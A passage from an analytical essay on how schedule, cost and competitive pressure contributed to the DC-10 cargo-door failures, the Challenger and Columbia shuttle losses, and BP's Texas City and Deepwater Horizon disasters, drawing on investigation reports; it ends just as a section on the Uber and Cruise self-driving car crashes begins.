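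The contract is the best documented of the three explanations, and it would have discouraged Convair from speaking up even if Lockheed had never built an airliner. Its effect on the crash is harder to judge. McDonnell Douglas already knew about the 1970 test and the Windsor incident, so a warning from Convair might have changed nothing. But McDonnell Douglas would have found its repairs harder to defend if the door's designers had warned it in writing that the repairs would not work.

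Lockheed faced the same competitive pressure but built a wider safety margin into at least one system of its TriStar, which is some evidence that rivalry alone did not produce the DC-10's faults. The clearest difference is in the hydraulics. According to Fielder, the TriStar had four independent hydraulic systems, one of them with a valve that could stop a leak near the tail engine, while the DC-10 had three and no such valve. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart and drained all three systems, and more than a hundred people died in the crash landing at Sioux City, Iowa.

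That is weak evidence about cargo doors, however. The FAA's 1975 order on floors also covered the TriStar, the 747 and the Airbus A300, so it is not clear that Lockheed had solved the problem that made a lost door so dangerous.

The 747 is also a useful comparison because it had no competitor of its size. A cargo door on a Pan Am 747 came open in 1987, and Boeing and the FAA were slow to act. In February 1989, a United Airlines 747 lost a cargo door after leaving Honolulu, and nine passengers were thrown out and lost at sea. The NTSB listed the delay after the Pan Am incident as a contributing cause. Despite the Paris crash, the FAA did not begin reviewing the cargo doors of other airliners until after the accident near Honolulu and another that March.

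## Challenger and Columbia: schedule pressure at NASA

NASA lost the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 and *Columbia* in February 2003, each with a crew of seven. Unlike McDonnell Douglas, which competed with Lockheed, NASA had no direct commercial rival, but both times it was trying to keep to a schedule that strained its staff and equipment. The accidents therefore help show whether production pressure is dangerous when it does not come from competition.

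At the time of the *Challenger* accident, the shuttle carried satellites for paying customers, who could choose Europe's Ariane rocket instead. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) attributes part of the trouble to NASA's attempt to become a "quasicompetitive business operation". After the accident, President Reagan took the shuttle out of the commercial satellite business, so *Columbia* is a clearer example than *Challenger* of schedule pressure without commercial competition.

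### The booster joint

Two solid rocket boosters, made by Morton Thiokol in Utah, helped lift each shuttle. Workers assembled each booster from steel segments, fitting the rim of one into a slot in the rim of the next. Two thin rubber O-rings ran around each joint to keep the burning gas in, and putty protected them from the heat. At ignition, gas pressure was supposed to push the first ring into the gap and seal the joint. If that ring failed, the second was supposed to hold the seal.

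In 1977 Thiokol filled a booster case with water under high pressure and found that the two rims bent apart, although its engineers had calculated that they would press together. As the gap widened, the second ring could lose contact with the metal. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He also drafted two memos of protest for his superior to sign. A presidential commission chaired by William Rogers, a former secretary of state, later looked for a reply and found none, according to its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*.

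Cost had influenced NASA's choice of builder. In 1973 its evaluators ranked Thiokol last of four bidders on design and development, but Thiokol's bid was the cheapest, and the officials who chose the company thought its technical weaknesses "were readily correctable".

In 1982, Marshall's managers accepted that the second ring might not work as a backup. They reclassified the joint as Criticality 1, meaning that a single failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, so officials signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next flight. Several managers still believed that the second ring would work in all but the worst cases.

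Cold made the problem worse because it stiffened the rubber, and stiff rubber is slow to follow a widening gap. In 1985 Thiokol squeezed an O-ring between metal plates and then moved them apart about as fast as the joint opened. At 100°F (38°C) the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F (10°C) it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. In flight, the second ring had only a slight chance of sealing if the first failed more than about a third of a second after ignition.

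### How erosion became acceptable

Nobody had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, it eroded one of them by 0.053 inches, and managers did not mention this at the top-level review before the next flight. After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring had still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. NASA accepted the difference as a safety margin, although it was only about 5 per cent and depended on the calculation being right.

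The calculation proved wrong in April 1985, when gas eroded a ring in a nozzle joint, at the lower end of a booster, to a depth of 0.171 inches. That ring never sealed. The second ring held but was also damaged. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which was supposed to stop flights until NASA had resolved the problem or could justify flying. He then waived it for each flight that followed.

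Mulloy's justification was that workers had tested the nozzle joint for leaks at too low an air pressure, so the putty had hidden a bad ring. They would now use 200 pounds per square inch. But NASA and Thiokol knew that high-pressure tests blew holes in the putty, through which hot gas could reach the ring. Nozzle joints had shown damage or leakage on 12 per cent of flights at the original test pressure, 56 per cent after the first increase, and 88 per cent after the second.

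Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, pointed out to Mulloy that if the analysis had been wrong about the nozzle joint, it was also suspect for the joints between segments. He could only repeat the explanation about the leak test.

Normalization of deviance fits these records much better than it fits the design of MCAS. Reviewers compared each flight's damage with damage they had already accepted, and treated its familiarity as a reason to fly. Reports also lost information as they moved up the hierarchy. In February 1985, after the coldest flight so far, Thiokol told Marshall that low temperatures made leaks more likely. An 18-page briefing that included this warning was reduced to a single chart at NASA headquarters, and the chart did not mention temperature.

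Some engineers never got used to the damage. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned that a failure in a joint between segments would mean "loss of human life" and asked for a team to work on the seals. Thiokol set one up, but in October Robert Ebeling, who managed final assembly, began a report on its progress with the word "HELP!" In December Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although nobody had solved it. Brian Russell, who had drafted the request, told the commission he did so "because I was asked to do it."

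### Twenty-four flights a year

NASA had promised that the shuttle would make space travel routine and economical, which required frequent flights. An early plan called for one a week. By 1985 the goal was 24 a year by 1990, but only nine flew in 1985. The Rogers Commission doubted that NASA could have managed the 15 planned for 1986. The agency's two simulators could train crews for no more than 12 to 15 flights a year. Technicians took 45 parts from other shuttles to get *Challenger* ready. Some contract employees in Florida worked 72 hours a week or more, and fatigue contributed to a serious mistake during an attempted launch on 6 January 1986.

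The high flight rate also left less time to learn from damage. A shuttle launched on 12 January 1986, with its booster joints at 58°F, came back with an eroded O-ring between two booster segments, another case of damage on a cold day. Inspectors finished examining the boosters on 19 January, four days after the formal review that was supposed to consider such damage had declared *Challenger* ready.

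The House Committee on Science and Technology concluded that the drive for 24 flights a year had directly contributed to unsafe launches. Its clearest example is the decision to keep flying during a planned 27-month programme to correct the joint. The committee found that nobody had suggested grounding the shuttles until they had a new joint, which would have wrecked the schedule. Ebeling had told colleagues that Thiokol should stop shipping boosters, but he admitted that he had not told "the right people". The schedule is a convincing reason for NASA not to have considered grounding the fleet, but its managers also believed the joint was safe, which would have been reason enough.

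### The night before the launch

On 27 January forecasters expected a temperature of 26°F (−3°C) at launch the next morning. The lowest joint temperature on any earlier flight was 53°F (12°C). That evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended by telephone that NASA not launch below 53°F. Boisjoly described the soot he had found behind the O-rings after the 53°F flight as black as coal. When someone asked him to quantify his concern, he said he could not. Someone else pointed out that soot had also got past the rings on a flight at 75°F.

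George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but added that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, and reportedly asked whether the company wanted him to wait until April to launch. He later said he might have used some of those words.

Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Jerry Mason, the most senior executive present, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Mason then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend the launch.

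Lund told the Rogers Commission that the burden of proof had been reversed. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," he said, and he and his colleagues could not. He added that he did not notice the reversal until days later.

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position "to accommodate a major customer". Mason denied that NASA's remarks had made much difference to him. The contract, which NASA had originally valued at about $800 million, gave Thiokol a reason to keep NASA happy, and the House committee found that NASA's contract incentives mainly emphasised cost and schedule. But the same commercial interest could also favour safety. In July 1985 Boisjoly had warned that NASA might give the work to a competitor if Thiokol did not solve the seal problem. The threat of losing the contract was a reason to fix the joint over several months, but also a reason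 to give way during one telephone call with an impatient customer.

Mulloy considered the matter settled at his level, so the officials with final authority over the launch never heard that Thiokol had objected. The launch director later said he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known. The commission found no evidence of outside pressure, despite rumours that the White House had wanted *Challenger* in orbit for the president's State of the Union address.

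*Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January, after seals failed in the joint between the two lower segments of its right booster. The air temperature at liftoff was 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine, and the commission estimated that the joint was at 31°F.

### The flights left off the graph

During the teleconference, participants compared the temperatures of the flights with O-ring damage. These ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern, so temperature did not seem to matter. But the participants had left out the flights without damage, and nearly all the evidence about temperature came from comparing the two groups.

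The shuttle had flown 24 times before the *Challenger* accident, but only 23 flights left usable booster records because the boosters from one flight sank. Simonoff (1999) lists those 23 flights by temperature. The commission's records also give the pressure of the leak tests, which could themselves have caused damage. The table covers only the joints between segments, where *Challenger*'s booster failed.

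| Joint temperature | Flights with damage, all 23 | Flights with damage, leak test at 200 pounds per square inch |
|---|---|---|
| 53 to 63°F | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 66 to 81°F | 3 of 19 | 2 of 11 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 250. All four came after NASA had raised the pressure of the leak tests, so the tests might explain some of the pattern. Among only the flights tested at the higher pressure, the chance is still about 1 in 90. These figures slightly overstate the evidence, because the line between cold and warm was drawn after seeing the results. Even so, the full record gave good reason to postpone the launch. The 75°F flight was also weak evidence against the engineers' argument, since its rings had let soot past but had not eroded.

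Accounts differ on who made the mistake. A statistics textbook's *Case study* says the booster engineers left out the undamaged flights because they thought these carried no information about temperature. The Rogers Commission attributes the comparison to managers. The design writer Edward Tufte blamed the engineers' charts for failing to make their case, and Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) defended the engineers. Boisjoly was defending himself, but his point was fair, because the engineers had recommended against launching and had spent months trying to get better data on how cold affected the rings.

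The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley later used the 23 flights to estimate that these joints had at least a 13 per cent chance of catastrophic failure at 31°F. Waiting until the joints reached 60°F would have reduced the risk to about 2 per cent. The 13 per cent figure is uncertain because no shuttle had flown within 20 degrees of that temperature. The University of Waterloo has used the case to teach students the danger of judging a trend from part of the data.

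A 13 per cent risk is far too high for a crewed flight, but it also means *Challenger* might well have survived. Its safe return would have become another argument for flying in the cold. Managers already underestimated how dangerous the shuttle was. According to *Reflections on safety*, Feynman, a member of the commission, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

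### Mistake or misconduct

The Rogers Commission described managers who tolerated a growing risk, waived their own constraints and kept problems from their superiors. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission believed that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, but they failed to prevent a predictable accident. Vaughan argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* that the managers made a disastrous mistake and were not guilty of misconduct, although the commission's account can make them look like amoral calculators.

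Vaughan's case begins with the waivers. At NASA a waiver was the official procedure for flying with a known problem, though to an outsider it looks like a way around the rules. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her explanation that she had made rule violations "essential to misconduct, as I was defining it". Once she found that people had followed the rules, she needed another explanation for why they kept flying.

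She found it in a cycle that NASA and Thiokol repeated for years. A test or flight showed a sign of danger, and engineers formally acknowledged it. They reviewed the evidence and officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. The next time, they compared the damage with what they had last accepted rather than with the original design, which allowed none. Thiokol's engineers took part in this and supplied many of the analyses that supported flying.

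Vaughan accepts that there was pressure to keep to the schedule, but in her account people had absorbed it so thoroughly that they never had to weigh a deadline against the lives of the seven crew members. The normal demands of the job also worked against the engineers on the night before the launch, because NASA expected an argument against launching to come with numbers, and Boisjoly had photographs and a strong suspicion. Hardy testified that the discussion had been much like those before many earlier flights.

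Two facts outside her theory support her. A manager who really expected the joint to fail had almost nothing to gain by launching, because losing a shuttle would stop flights for far longer than a cold spell would, and the loss of Challenger stopped them for 32 months. The House committee also rejected the Rogers Commission's view that poor communication was the underlying problem. It found that information about the joint had reached every level of shuttle management, and that people who had seen it misjudged it for years.

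Allinson, who thinks Vaughan excuses the managers, objects especially to her description of the disaster as the "inevitable product" of two complex systems. He says her theory reduces the launch decision to a minor deviation from business as usual. He is right that the disaster was not inevitable. Lund had recommended against launching and Hardy had promised to respect Thiokol's advice, so the launch would probably not have gone ahead if Lund had stood by his recommendation.

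Following the rules does not rule out calculation either. Vaughan's theory explains the years of accepted erosion better than it explains the half-hour at Thiokol. By then the engineers were not treating the danger as normal, and Mason's remark about hats suggests he knew that the engineering answer differed from the management one. The remark doesn't show that he expected anyone to die. Thiokol's managers may have thought the risk was small and, despite their doubts, done what the customer wanted. That would be something between a sincere mistake and amoral calculation.

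### Foam strikes and a fixed date

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after *Columbia* lifted off, a suitcase-sized piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank and hit the front of the left wing. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas got in through the damage and destroyed the wing. Engineers later fired foam at a similar wing panel in a test for the Columbia Accident Investigation Board and made a hole about 16 inches across.

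NASA's original requirements did not allow the tank to shed foam, but according to the board's 2003 report, foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of the flights with usable pictures. The shuttles landed safely with dented heat tiles, which technicians repaired, and managers came to think of foam as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a piece from the same part of the tank hit one of the boosters. Managers decided not to classify the strike as an in-flight anomaly, a classification that would have made it harder to keep flying before they had resolved the problem. *Columbia* took off two flights later.

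This time the pressure came from the White House and Congress, which had in effect put NASA on probation because the International Space Station was billions of dollars over budget. NASA promised to complete the core of the American part of the station by launching a connecting module, Node 2, on 19 February 2004. Managers received a screensaver that counted down to that date, much like the countdown clocks in Boeing's conference rooms.

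*Columbia* was flying a research mission unrelated to the station, and NASA had already postponed it 13 times, so the flight itself was not rushed. The deadline still mattered because treating foam as a serious danger could have delayed the next station flights. The board thought the schedule might have begun to influence managers' decisions, including the one about the October strike. It also found that during *Columbia*'s flight, managers worried about the foam mostly because of the schedule, not because of the danger to the shuttle in orbit. This is stronger evidence than the screensaver because it concerns how managers handled the hazard itself.

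Engineers who saw film of the strike wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. NASA and contractor staff made three separate requests. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, looked for anyone with a formal requirement for the pictures, found nobody and ended the effort. She had not asked the engineers assessing the damage. One of their leaders, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but did not send it.

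Without pictures, the engineers relied on a computer model calibrated with debris hundreds of times smaller than the piece that had hit the shuttle. It predicted serious damage, but they discounted the result because the model usually overestimated damage. As in 1986, managers would not act until engineers proved that there was a danger, and this time the engineers could not prove it without the pictures they were asking for.

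Ham believed that foam could not bring down a shuttle and that nobody could do much about the damage during the flight anyway. Her first belief is a clear case of normalization, since it rested on years of strikes that had done no serious harm. The second was probably wrong. NASA later found, in a study the board requested, that another shuttle, *Atlantis*, might have rescued the crew if engineers had discovered the damage early enough. Normalization does not fully explain Ham's thinking, however, because in an email during the flight she called NASA's reasons for continuing to fly after the October strike "lousy". She saw that the argument was weak, but she was thinking about how to justify the next launch.

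### What NASA had not learned

The board concluded that NASA's organisation and culture had contributed as much to the loss of *Columbia* as the foam had. It also found that NASA had never corrected the institutional failures behind the *Challenger* accident. NASA had redesigned the booster joint and set up a safety office at its headquarters, but the shuttle programme still funded much of the safety staff who were supposed to check it. NASA knew about better arrangements, and *Reflections on safety* notes that just before the *Columbia* accident it was studying how the US Navy keeps its submarines safe.

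NASA heeded another lesson for longer. The Rogers Commission had warned that the country's reliance on the shuttle put "relentless pressure" on NASA to fly more often. NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* listed steps the agency had taken to reduce the demand for launches. By 2003 NASA again depended on the shuttle, this time to build the space station, and the programme's budget had lost about 40 per cent of its purchasing power in a decade. The board held the White House and Congress partly responsible for these pressures.

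The board's reading of the two accidents is very close to Vaughan's, but it does not independently confirm her theory, because she worked for the board and helped write the chapter comparing the accidents. The facts about the foam and the refused requests for pictures are strong evidence even without her interpretation.

When the shuttle returned to flight in July 2005, another large piece of foam came off the tank but missed the orbiter. NASA grounded the fleet for nearly a year, even though it still had a space station to finish and the government had told it to retire the shuttle by 2010.

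## Texas City and Deepwater Horizon: cost and time pressure at BP

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. On 20 April 2010 a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing 11 people on the rig *Deepwater Horizon*. BP was trying to save money at the refinery and time at the well, though no single rival was pressing it as Airbus had pressed Boeing. The Texas City investigators modelled their work on the *Columbia* inquiry, so they examined budgets and management as well as the equipment that failed.

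### The overfilled tower

The explosion happened while workers were restarting a unit that made ingredients for petrol. The unit included a 170-foot tower that separated lighter liquids from heavier ones. Operators were supposed to drain liquid from the tower while pumping more in, but one of them had closed the drain valve. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reports that operators filled the tower for more than three hours without draining it.

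The operators had false and incomplete readings. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. A separate high-level alarm did not sound, and the operator's screen showed how much liquid was leaving the unit but not how much was going in.

Liquid then spilled into a pipe that ran from the top of the tower down to three relief valves 148 feet below. Its weight raised the pressure at the valves from about 21 to 64 pounds per square inch, and they opened for six minutes. The liquid went into a blowdown drum, a vessel meant to catch such releases, but the drum was too small and its stack was open to the air. Flammable liquid shot out of the stack and evaporated into a cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. All the dead were contractors working in or near temporary office trailers. BP had put trailers as close as 121 feet from the drum and had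 not cleared the area for the restart, even though its own policy required it.

### Budget cuts and the missing flare

BP's investigators emphasised that staff had not followed procedures, according to EHS Today's *BP* (2005). That was true, but the Chemical Safety Board found that the procedures were out of date and did not deal with recurring problems at restarts, so operators believed they could alter them. The operators were probably also tired, having worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. A staffing study had recommended an extra control-room operator for every restart of the unit, but BP had not assigned one. It had also cut the central training department from 28 people to eight.

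BP merged with Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, in 1999. It aimed to cut the budget by 25 per cent that year and by another 25 per cent in 2005, although much of the equipment was in disrepair. Amoco had also cut costs and failed to invest during the 1990s, so the neglect began before the merger. The 2005 cut probably came too late to explain much of the equipment's condition in March of that year.

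The best evidence that saving money led to deaths concerns a flare, a system that traps escaping liquid and burns off the gas. In 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, cited a similar drum at the refinery as unsafe but withdrew the citation in a settlement. In 1997 Amoco replaced the unit's drum with another of the same kind, although its own standards called for something safer, such as a flare. In 2002 BP engineers proposed connecting the drum to a flare, but BP chose another option, partly because it was cheaper. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, the board determined that a flare would have prevented the accident or made it much less severe. Boeing's records don't link cost as clearly to MCAS's reliance on a single sensor.

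Flammable material had escaped from the same stack in eight serious incidents, and the tower had held too much liquid during most restarts, but neither Amoco nor BP had investigated these warnings. Normalization of deviance explains the operators' behaviour well, but it is less convincing for managers, who had received a series of critical audits and studies. One key risk identified for 2005 was "Texas City kills someone". Whoever wrote that may have been thinking of a single death rather than an explosion, since 23 people had died at the refinery in the previous 30 years, or about one every 16 months.

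### Injury rates and major hazards

Managers were also reassured by Texas City's very low injury rate. OSHA calculates this rate as the number of recordable injuries and illnesses a year for every 100 full-time workers. OSHA leaves out deaths, while BP included them but counted each death the same as an injury.

After the explosion, the Chemical Safety Board urged BP to commission an outside review of its safety culture. James Baker, a former secretary of state, led the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel. According to CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*, the panel's main finding was that BP had worked hard on personal safety, which means preventing injuries such as those from falls, but not on process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases. BP had taken its improving injury rates as a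 sign that it was controlling these larger hazards too.

A hypothetical refinery with 2,000 workers shows why that was a mistake. Suppose it has 20 injuries a year, or 1 per 100 workers. Better handrails and gloves might reduce that to 10, and managers would see the improvement within a year. If neglected maintenance meanwhile doubled the yearly chance of an explosion from 1 in 100 to 1 in 50, there would still be a 98 per cent chance of no explosion that year. The lower injury rate would not reflect the increased risk of an explosion.

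The panel found serious process safety problems at all five of BP's American refineries. This suggests that the trouble at Texas City did not come only from its previous owner, but the panel was not asked to determine what caused the explosion. OSHA had made much the same mistake as BP by concentrating its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates. After the explosion it found 301 wilful violations at Texas City, for which BP paid a $21 million fine, then the largest in OSHA's history.

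### How the Macondo well blew out

The *Deepwater Horizon* was drilling a well called Macondo in about 5,000 feet of water in the Gulf. BP designed the well and directed the work, Transocean owned and operated the rig, and Halliburton supplied the cement. Drillers hold back oil and gas by filling a well with a heavy fluid called mud. If the mud is too light, gas gets in, but if it is too heavy, it cracks the rock and leaks away. On 9 April the mud cracked the rock near the bottom of Macondo. BP decided that it could not safely go much deeper and stopped at 18,360 feet, 1,840 feet short of its target.

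BP then had to seal the well so that a smaller, cheaper rig could later prepare it for production. The crew lowered a steel casing into the hole and pumped cement down it so that the cement would flow out at the bottom and fill the space around the casing. To avoid cracking the rock again, BP used little cement, pumped it slowly and had Halliburton lighten it with nitrogen bubbles. These choices protected the rock but made a good seal harder to achieve, according to *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, by the presidential commission on the spill. Three of Halliburton's four laboratory tests indicated that the foamed cement would be unstable. The fourth was more favourable, but Halliburton may not have had the result before it pumped the cement.

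*Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2014) gives a different explanation for the failed seal. Judge Carl Barbier agreed that the cement was unstable but found that this did not cause the blowout. In his view, the bottom section of the casing broke open while the crew tried to operate its valves, and the cement went to the wrong place.

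On 20 April the crew tested the seal by lowering the pressure inside the well. They replaced some of the mud with seawater, opened the drill pipe to let the pressure fall to zero, and closed it again. If the cement was holding, the pressure would stay at zero. On the first attempt they could not get it below 266 pounds per square inch, and it then rose to 1,262. It fell to zero on the next two attempts, but rose to at least 773 after the second and to 1,400 after the third.

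BP's two supervisors on the rig later said that an experienced Transocean worker had attributed this to a "bladder effect", in which heavy mud pressed on a rubber seal and raised the pressure below it. One of the supervisors insisted on repeating the test through a second pipe, the kill line. Nothing flowed from it for 30 minutes, but the pressure in the drill pipe stayed at 1,400 psi. Both pipes led to the same place, so their pressures should have matched. At about 8 p.m. the supervisors accepted the kill line result and declared the test a success. The commission concluded that only a leak into the well could explain the pressure in the drill pipe.

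BP's wish to avoid waste disposal may have contributed to the false result. The crew needed a fluid to separate the mud from the seawater, and BP had them make it from materials left over from earlier work, which let BP dump the mixture at sea instead of treating it as hazardous waste onshore. Nobody at BP or on the rig had used such a mixture for this purpose or tested it thoroughly, and it may have clogged the kill line.

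The crew kept replacing mud with seawater, which removed the weight holding back the gas. From about 9 p.m., they missed signs of rising pressure. By the time mud burst onto the rig floor some 40 minutes later, gas was already above the blowout preventer, a 400-ton stack of valves on the seabed. The rig exploded at about 9:49.

The blowout preventer, the last barrier, had blades that could cut through the drill pipe and seal the well. An automatic system should have closed them once the explosion cut the connections to the rig. Later tests showed that one of the preventer's two control units had weak batteries and the other had a faulty valve. Barbier found that poor maintenance had disabled the automatic system and that the blades would otherwise have sealed the well, which leaked oil into the Gulf for 87 days.

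Transocean had a warning four months earlier, when gas entered one of its North Sea rigs after a similar test seemed successful. That crew closed the well in time. Transocean circulated the lessons on 14 April, but only to its North Sea staff.

### Thirty-eight days late

BP's Macondo well was at least 38 days behind schedule when it blew out, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011). BP had planned to spend $96 million on the well and by then had spent more than $142 million. Hiring the rig cost about $533,000 a day. Fred Bartlit, the commission's chief counsel, put the full cost of running such a rig at about $1.5 million a day. At that rate, 38 days would cost $57 million, and BP's last estimate allowed for an overrun of up to $58 million.

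BP compared the time each task took with the fastest time on record. Early in 2010 David Sims, a senior manager, wrote that the top priority for him and John Guide, who led the Macondo team, was completing wells within their target times. Guide's 2009 appraisal praised him for championing an "every dollar counts culture". That year his supervisor also wrote that Guide needed to raise his safety performance to the level of his drilling performance.

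The appraisals also show that BP still used the measure the Baker Panel had criticised. BP judged Guide's safety performance in 2009 by the number of recordable injuries, which does not measure the chance of a blowout. When the team listed the risks to the well, it included their effects on time and cost but not on safety. An internal review had warned in 2008 that BP's engineers and operating staff in the Gulf did not fully understand major hazards, but BP did not introduce stronger risk assessments in time for Macondo.

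These records are good evidence of production pressure but weaker evidence of competitive pressure. One expert told the commission that drillers compete to be the fastest, but BP's documents are mostly about what the rig cost. Nearly all the staff who later discussed the matter said they had felt no unusual pressure to hurry, though they had an obvious reason to say so.

### Nine risky decisions

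The commission listed nine decisions that increased the risk of a blowout. A safer alternative was available for each, and seven of the nine decisions saved time.

| Decision | Did it save time? | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Not waiting for more centralisers, which keep the casing in the middle of the hole | Yes | BP onshore |
| Not waiting for cement test results or redesigning the cement | Yes | Halliburton, perhaps with BP, onshore |
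| Not using instruments to check the finished cement | Yes | BP onshore |
| Using leftover materials to separate mud from seawater | Yes | BP onshore |
| Removing mud from the pipe above the seabed before adding a second cement plug | Unclear | BP onshore |
| Planning to set that plug 3,000 feet below the seabed, in seawater | Unclear | BP onshore, with the regulator's approval |
| Not installing extra physical barriers | Yes | BP onshore |
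| Not investigating the strange pressure readings further | Yes | BP, perhaps with Transocean, on the rig |
| Bypassing the tanks that help detect leaks and doing other jobs at the same time | Yes | Transocean, perhaps with BP, on the rig |

The score of seven out of nine is weaker evidence than it looks, because the commission chose these as examples of decisions that increased risk while potentially saving time. It did not list the occasions when BP gave something up for safety, such as when it stopped drilling short of its target depth. The table is better evidence that BP had safer options.

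The regulator was a weak check on these decisions. The Minerals Management Service did not require the pressure test that the crew misread, and one of its officials approved the unusually deep plug in less than 90 minutes.

The decision about centralisers is the best documented. BP had six, and Halliburton's computer model showed that the well needed more, so a BP manager had 15 flown to the rig. Guide objected that they were the wrong type and might come off in the hole. He also wrote that "it will take 10 hrs to install them", which would have cost about $625,000 at Bartlit's daily rate. BP used only six, and Brett Cocales, a BP engineer, wrote to a colleague, "who cares, it's done, end of story, [we] will probably be fine".

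After that line, which critics often quote as proof of recklessness, Cocales said he would rather have to repair the cement than get the casing stuck. He was weighing one drilling problem against another, and he seems to have thought that bad cement would lead to a repair rather than an explosion. The commission could not establish that using only six centralisers had helped to cause the blowout.

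### The dispute over motive

On 8 November 2010 Bartlit told a public hearing that he had not seen anyone make "a conscious decision to favor dollars over safety", UPI (2010) reported. Sixty scientists publicly challenged him. Facing South's *Oil spill commission's missing document adds insight to Gulf investigation* (2010) describes the commission's list of 11 risky decisions that may have saved time. The commission had posted the list online by mistake and quickly removed it. A spokesman said the commission stood by the list and that Bartlit had been trying not to blame the workers who died.

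It is unclear whom Bartlit meant his claim to cover. *Money did not trump safety* (2010), a blog post, quotes an Associated Press report in which he limited it to people "on the rig that night". He also said in that report that money "enters in" when a job costs so much. But Snow, in *Macondo actions did not sacrifice safety to save money, panel told*, quotes him as including people onshore, who made seven of the nine decisions in the commission's table.

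A House committee had already inferred a motive from the pattern of decisions, writing in a letter that BP appeared to have made several dangerous choices "for economic reasons" (quoted in Oil Change International's *Time after time it appears that BP made decisions*). If BP's managers were amoral calculators, there should be evidence that someone recognised a greater chance of a blowout and accepted it for the savings. They should also have taken the safer option whenever it cost nothing.

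If the bias towards saving time were unconscious, each decision would seem reasonable to the person who made it, and nobody would add up the risks. Most of the mistakes would still save time, because managers notice a delay at once but may never notice a smaller safety margin. Disorganisation alone, by contrast, should also produce mistakes that waste time.

Unconscious bias fits the known evidence best. The engineers gave technical reasons for many of their choices, and the commission found no sign that anyone had formally assessed the combined risk to the cement. Disorganisation also played a part. BP repeatedly changed its plan for sealing the well in the last eight days, and the commission could not see why BP had chosen some of the riskier steps.

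The men who misread the pressure test were on the rig themselves, so they had strong reason to act if they believed the well was leaking. Less than a week after the explosion, Robert Kaluza, one of BP's supervisors, was still defending the bladder effect in an email as the explanation for the test result. Pat O'Bryan, a BP executive who had been visiting the rig during the test, replied with several lines of question marks. Kaluza may have been defending himself, but his explanation was so poor that he probably believed it. The staff onshore were in no physical danger, so the argument about personal risk does not apply to them.

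In his own 2011 report, Bartlit went further than he had at the hearing. He wrote that it was reasonable to infer that the delays and extra costs had affected decisions, consciously or not. The full commission said it could not tell whether anyone had consciously chosen a riskier option because it was cheaper.

Barbier was much harsher, ruling in September 2014 that the spill resulted from BP's gross negligence and wilful misconduct. The ruling nearly quadrupled the maximum penalty per barrel of oil. He wrote that a desire to save time and money was the main reason for a series of flawed decisions, according to Courthouse News. He put 67 per cent of the blame on BP and 30 per cent on Transocean, according to vLex's *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Legal Update*. That November he refused BP's request to amend his findings or hold a new trial (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana,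 2015).

A finding of gross negligence or wilful misconduct does not settle the dispute over motive. Barbier read gross negligence as an extreme lack of care, which requires no proof of what anyone was thinking. He read wilful misconduct as including recklessness, and one definition of recklessness he cited covers people who know the facts but fail to appreciate a danger that a reasonable person would see.

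His findings of fact are more relevant. BCLP (2014), a law firm, quotes him as saying that BP's negligent acts, "taken together", showed "a conscious disregard of known risks". He too inferred a state of mind from a pattern. But he had heard nearly two months of evidence at trial, while the commission had no power to compel testimony. Someone can disregard a known risk without deciding that money matters more than lives, so Barbier and Bartlit could both be right about the supervisors who saw 1,400 pounds of pressure and accepted a convenient explanation.

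## Self-driving cars: Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

On 18 March 2018 a self-driving test car belonging to Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. On 2 October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hit a woman in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Both companies were trying to catch up with Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. These accidents are a better test of the effects of rivalry than BP's, because both companies had a specific rival that was running cars in the same places.

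### The last six seconds in Tempe

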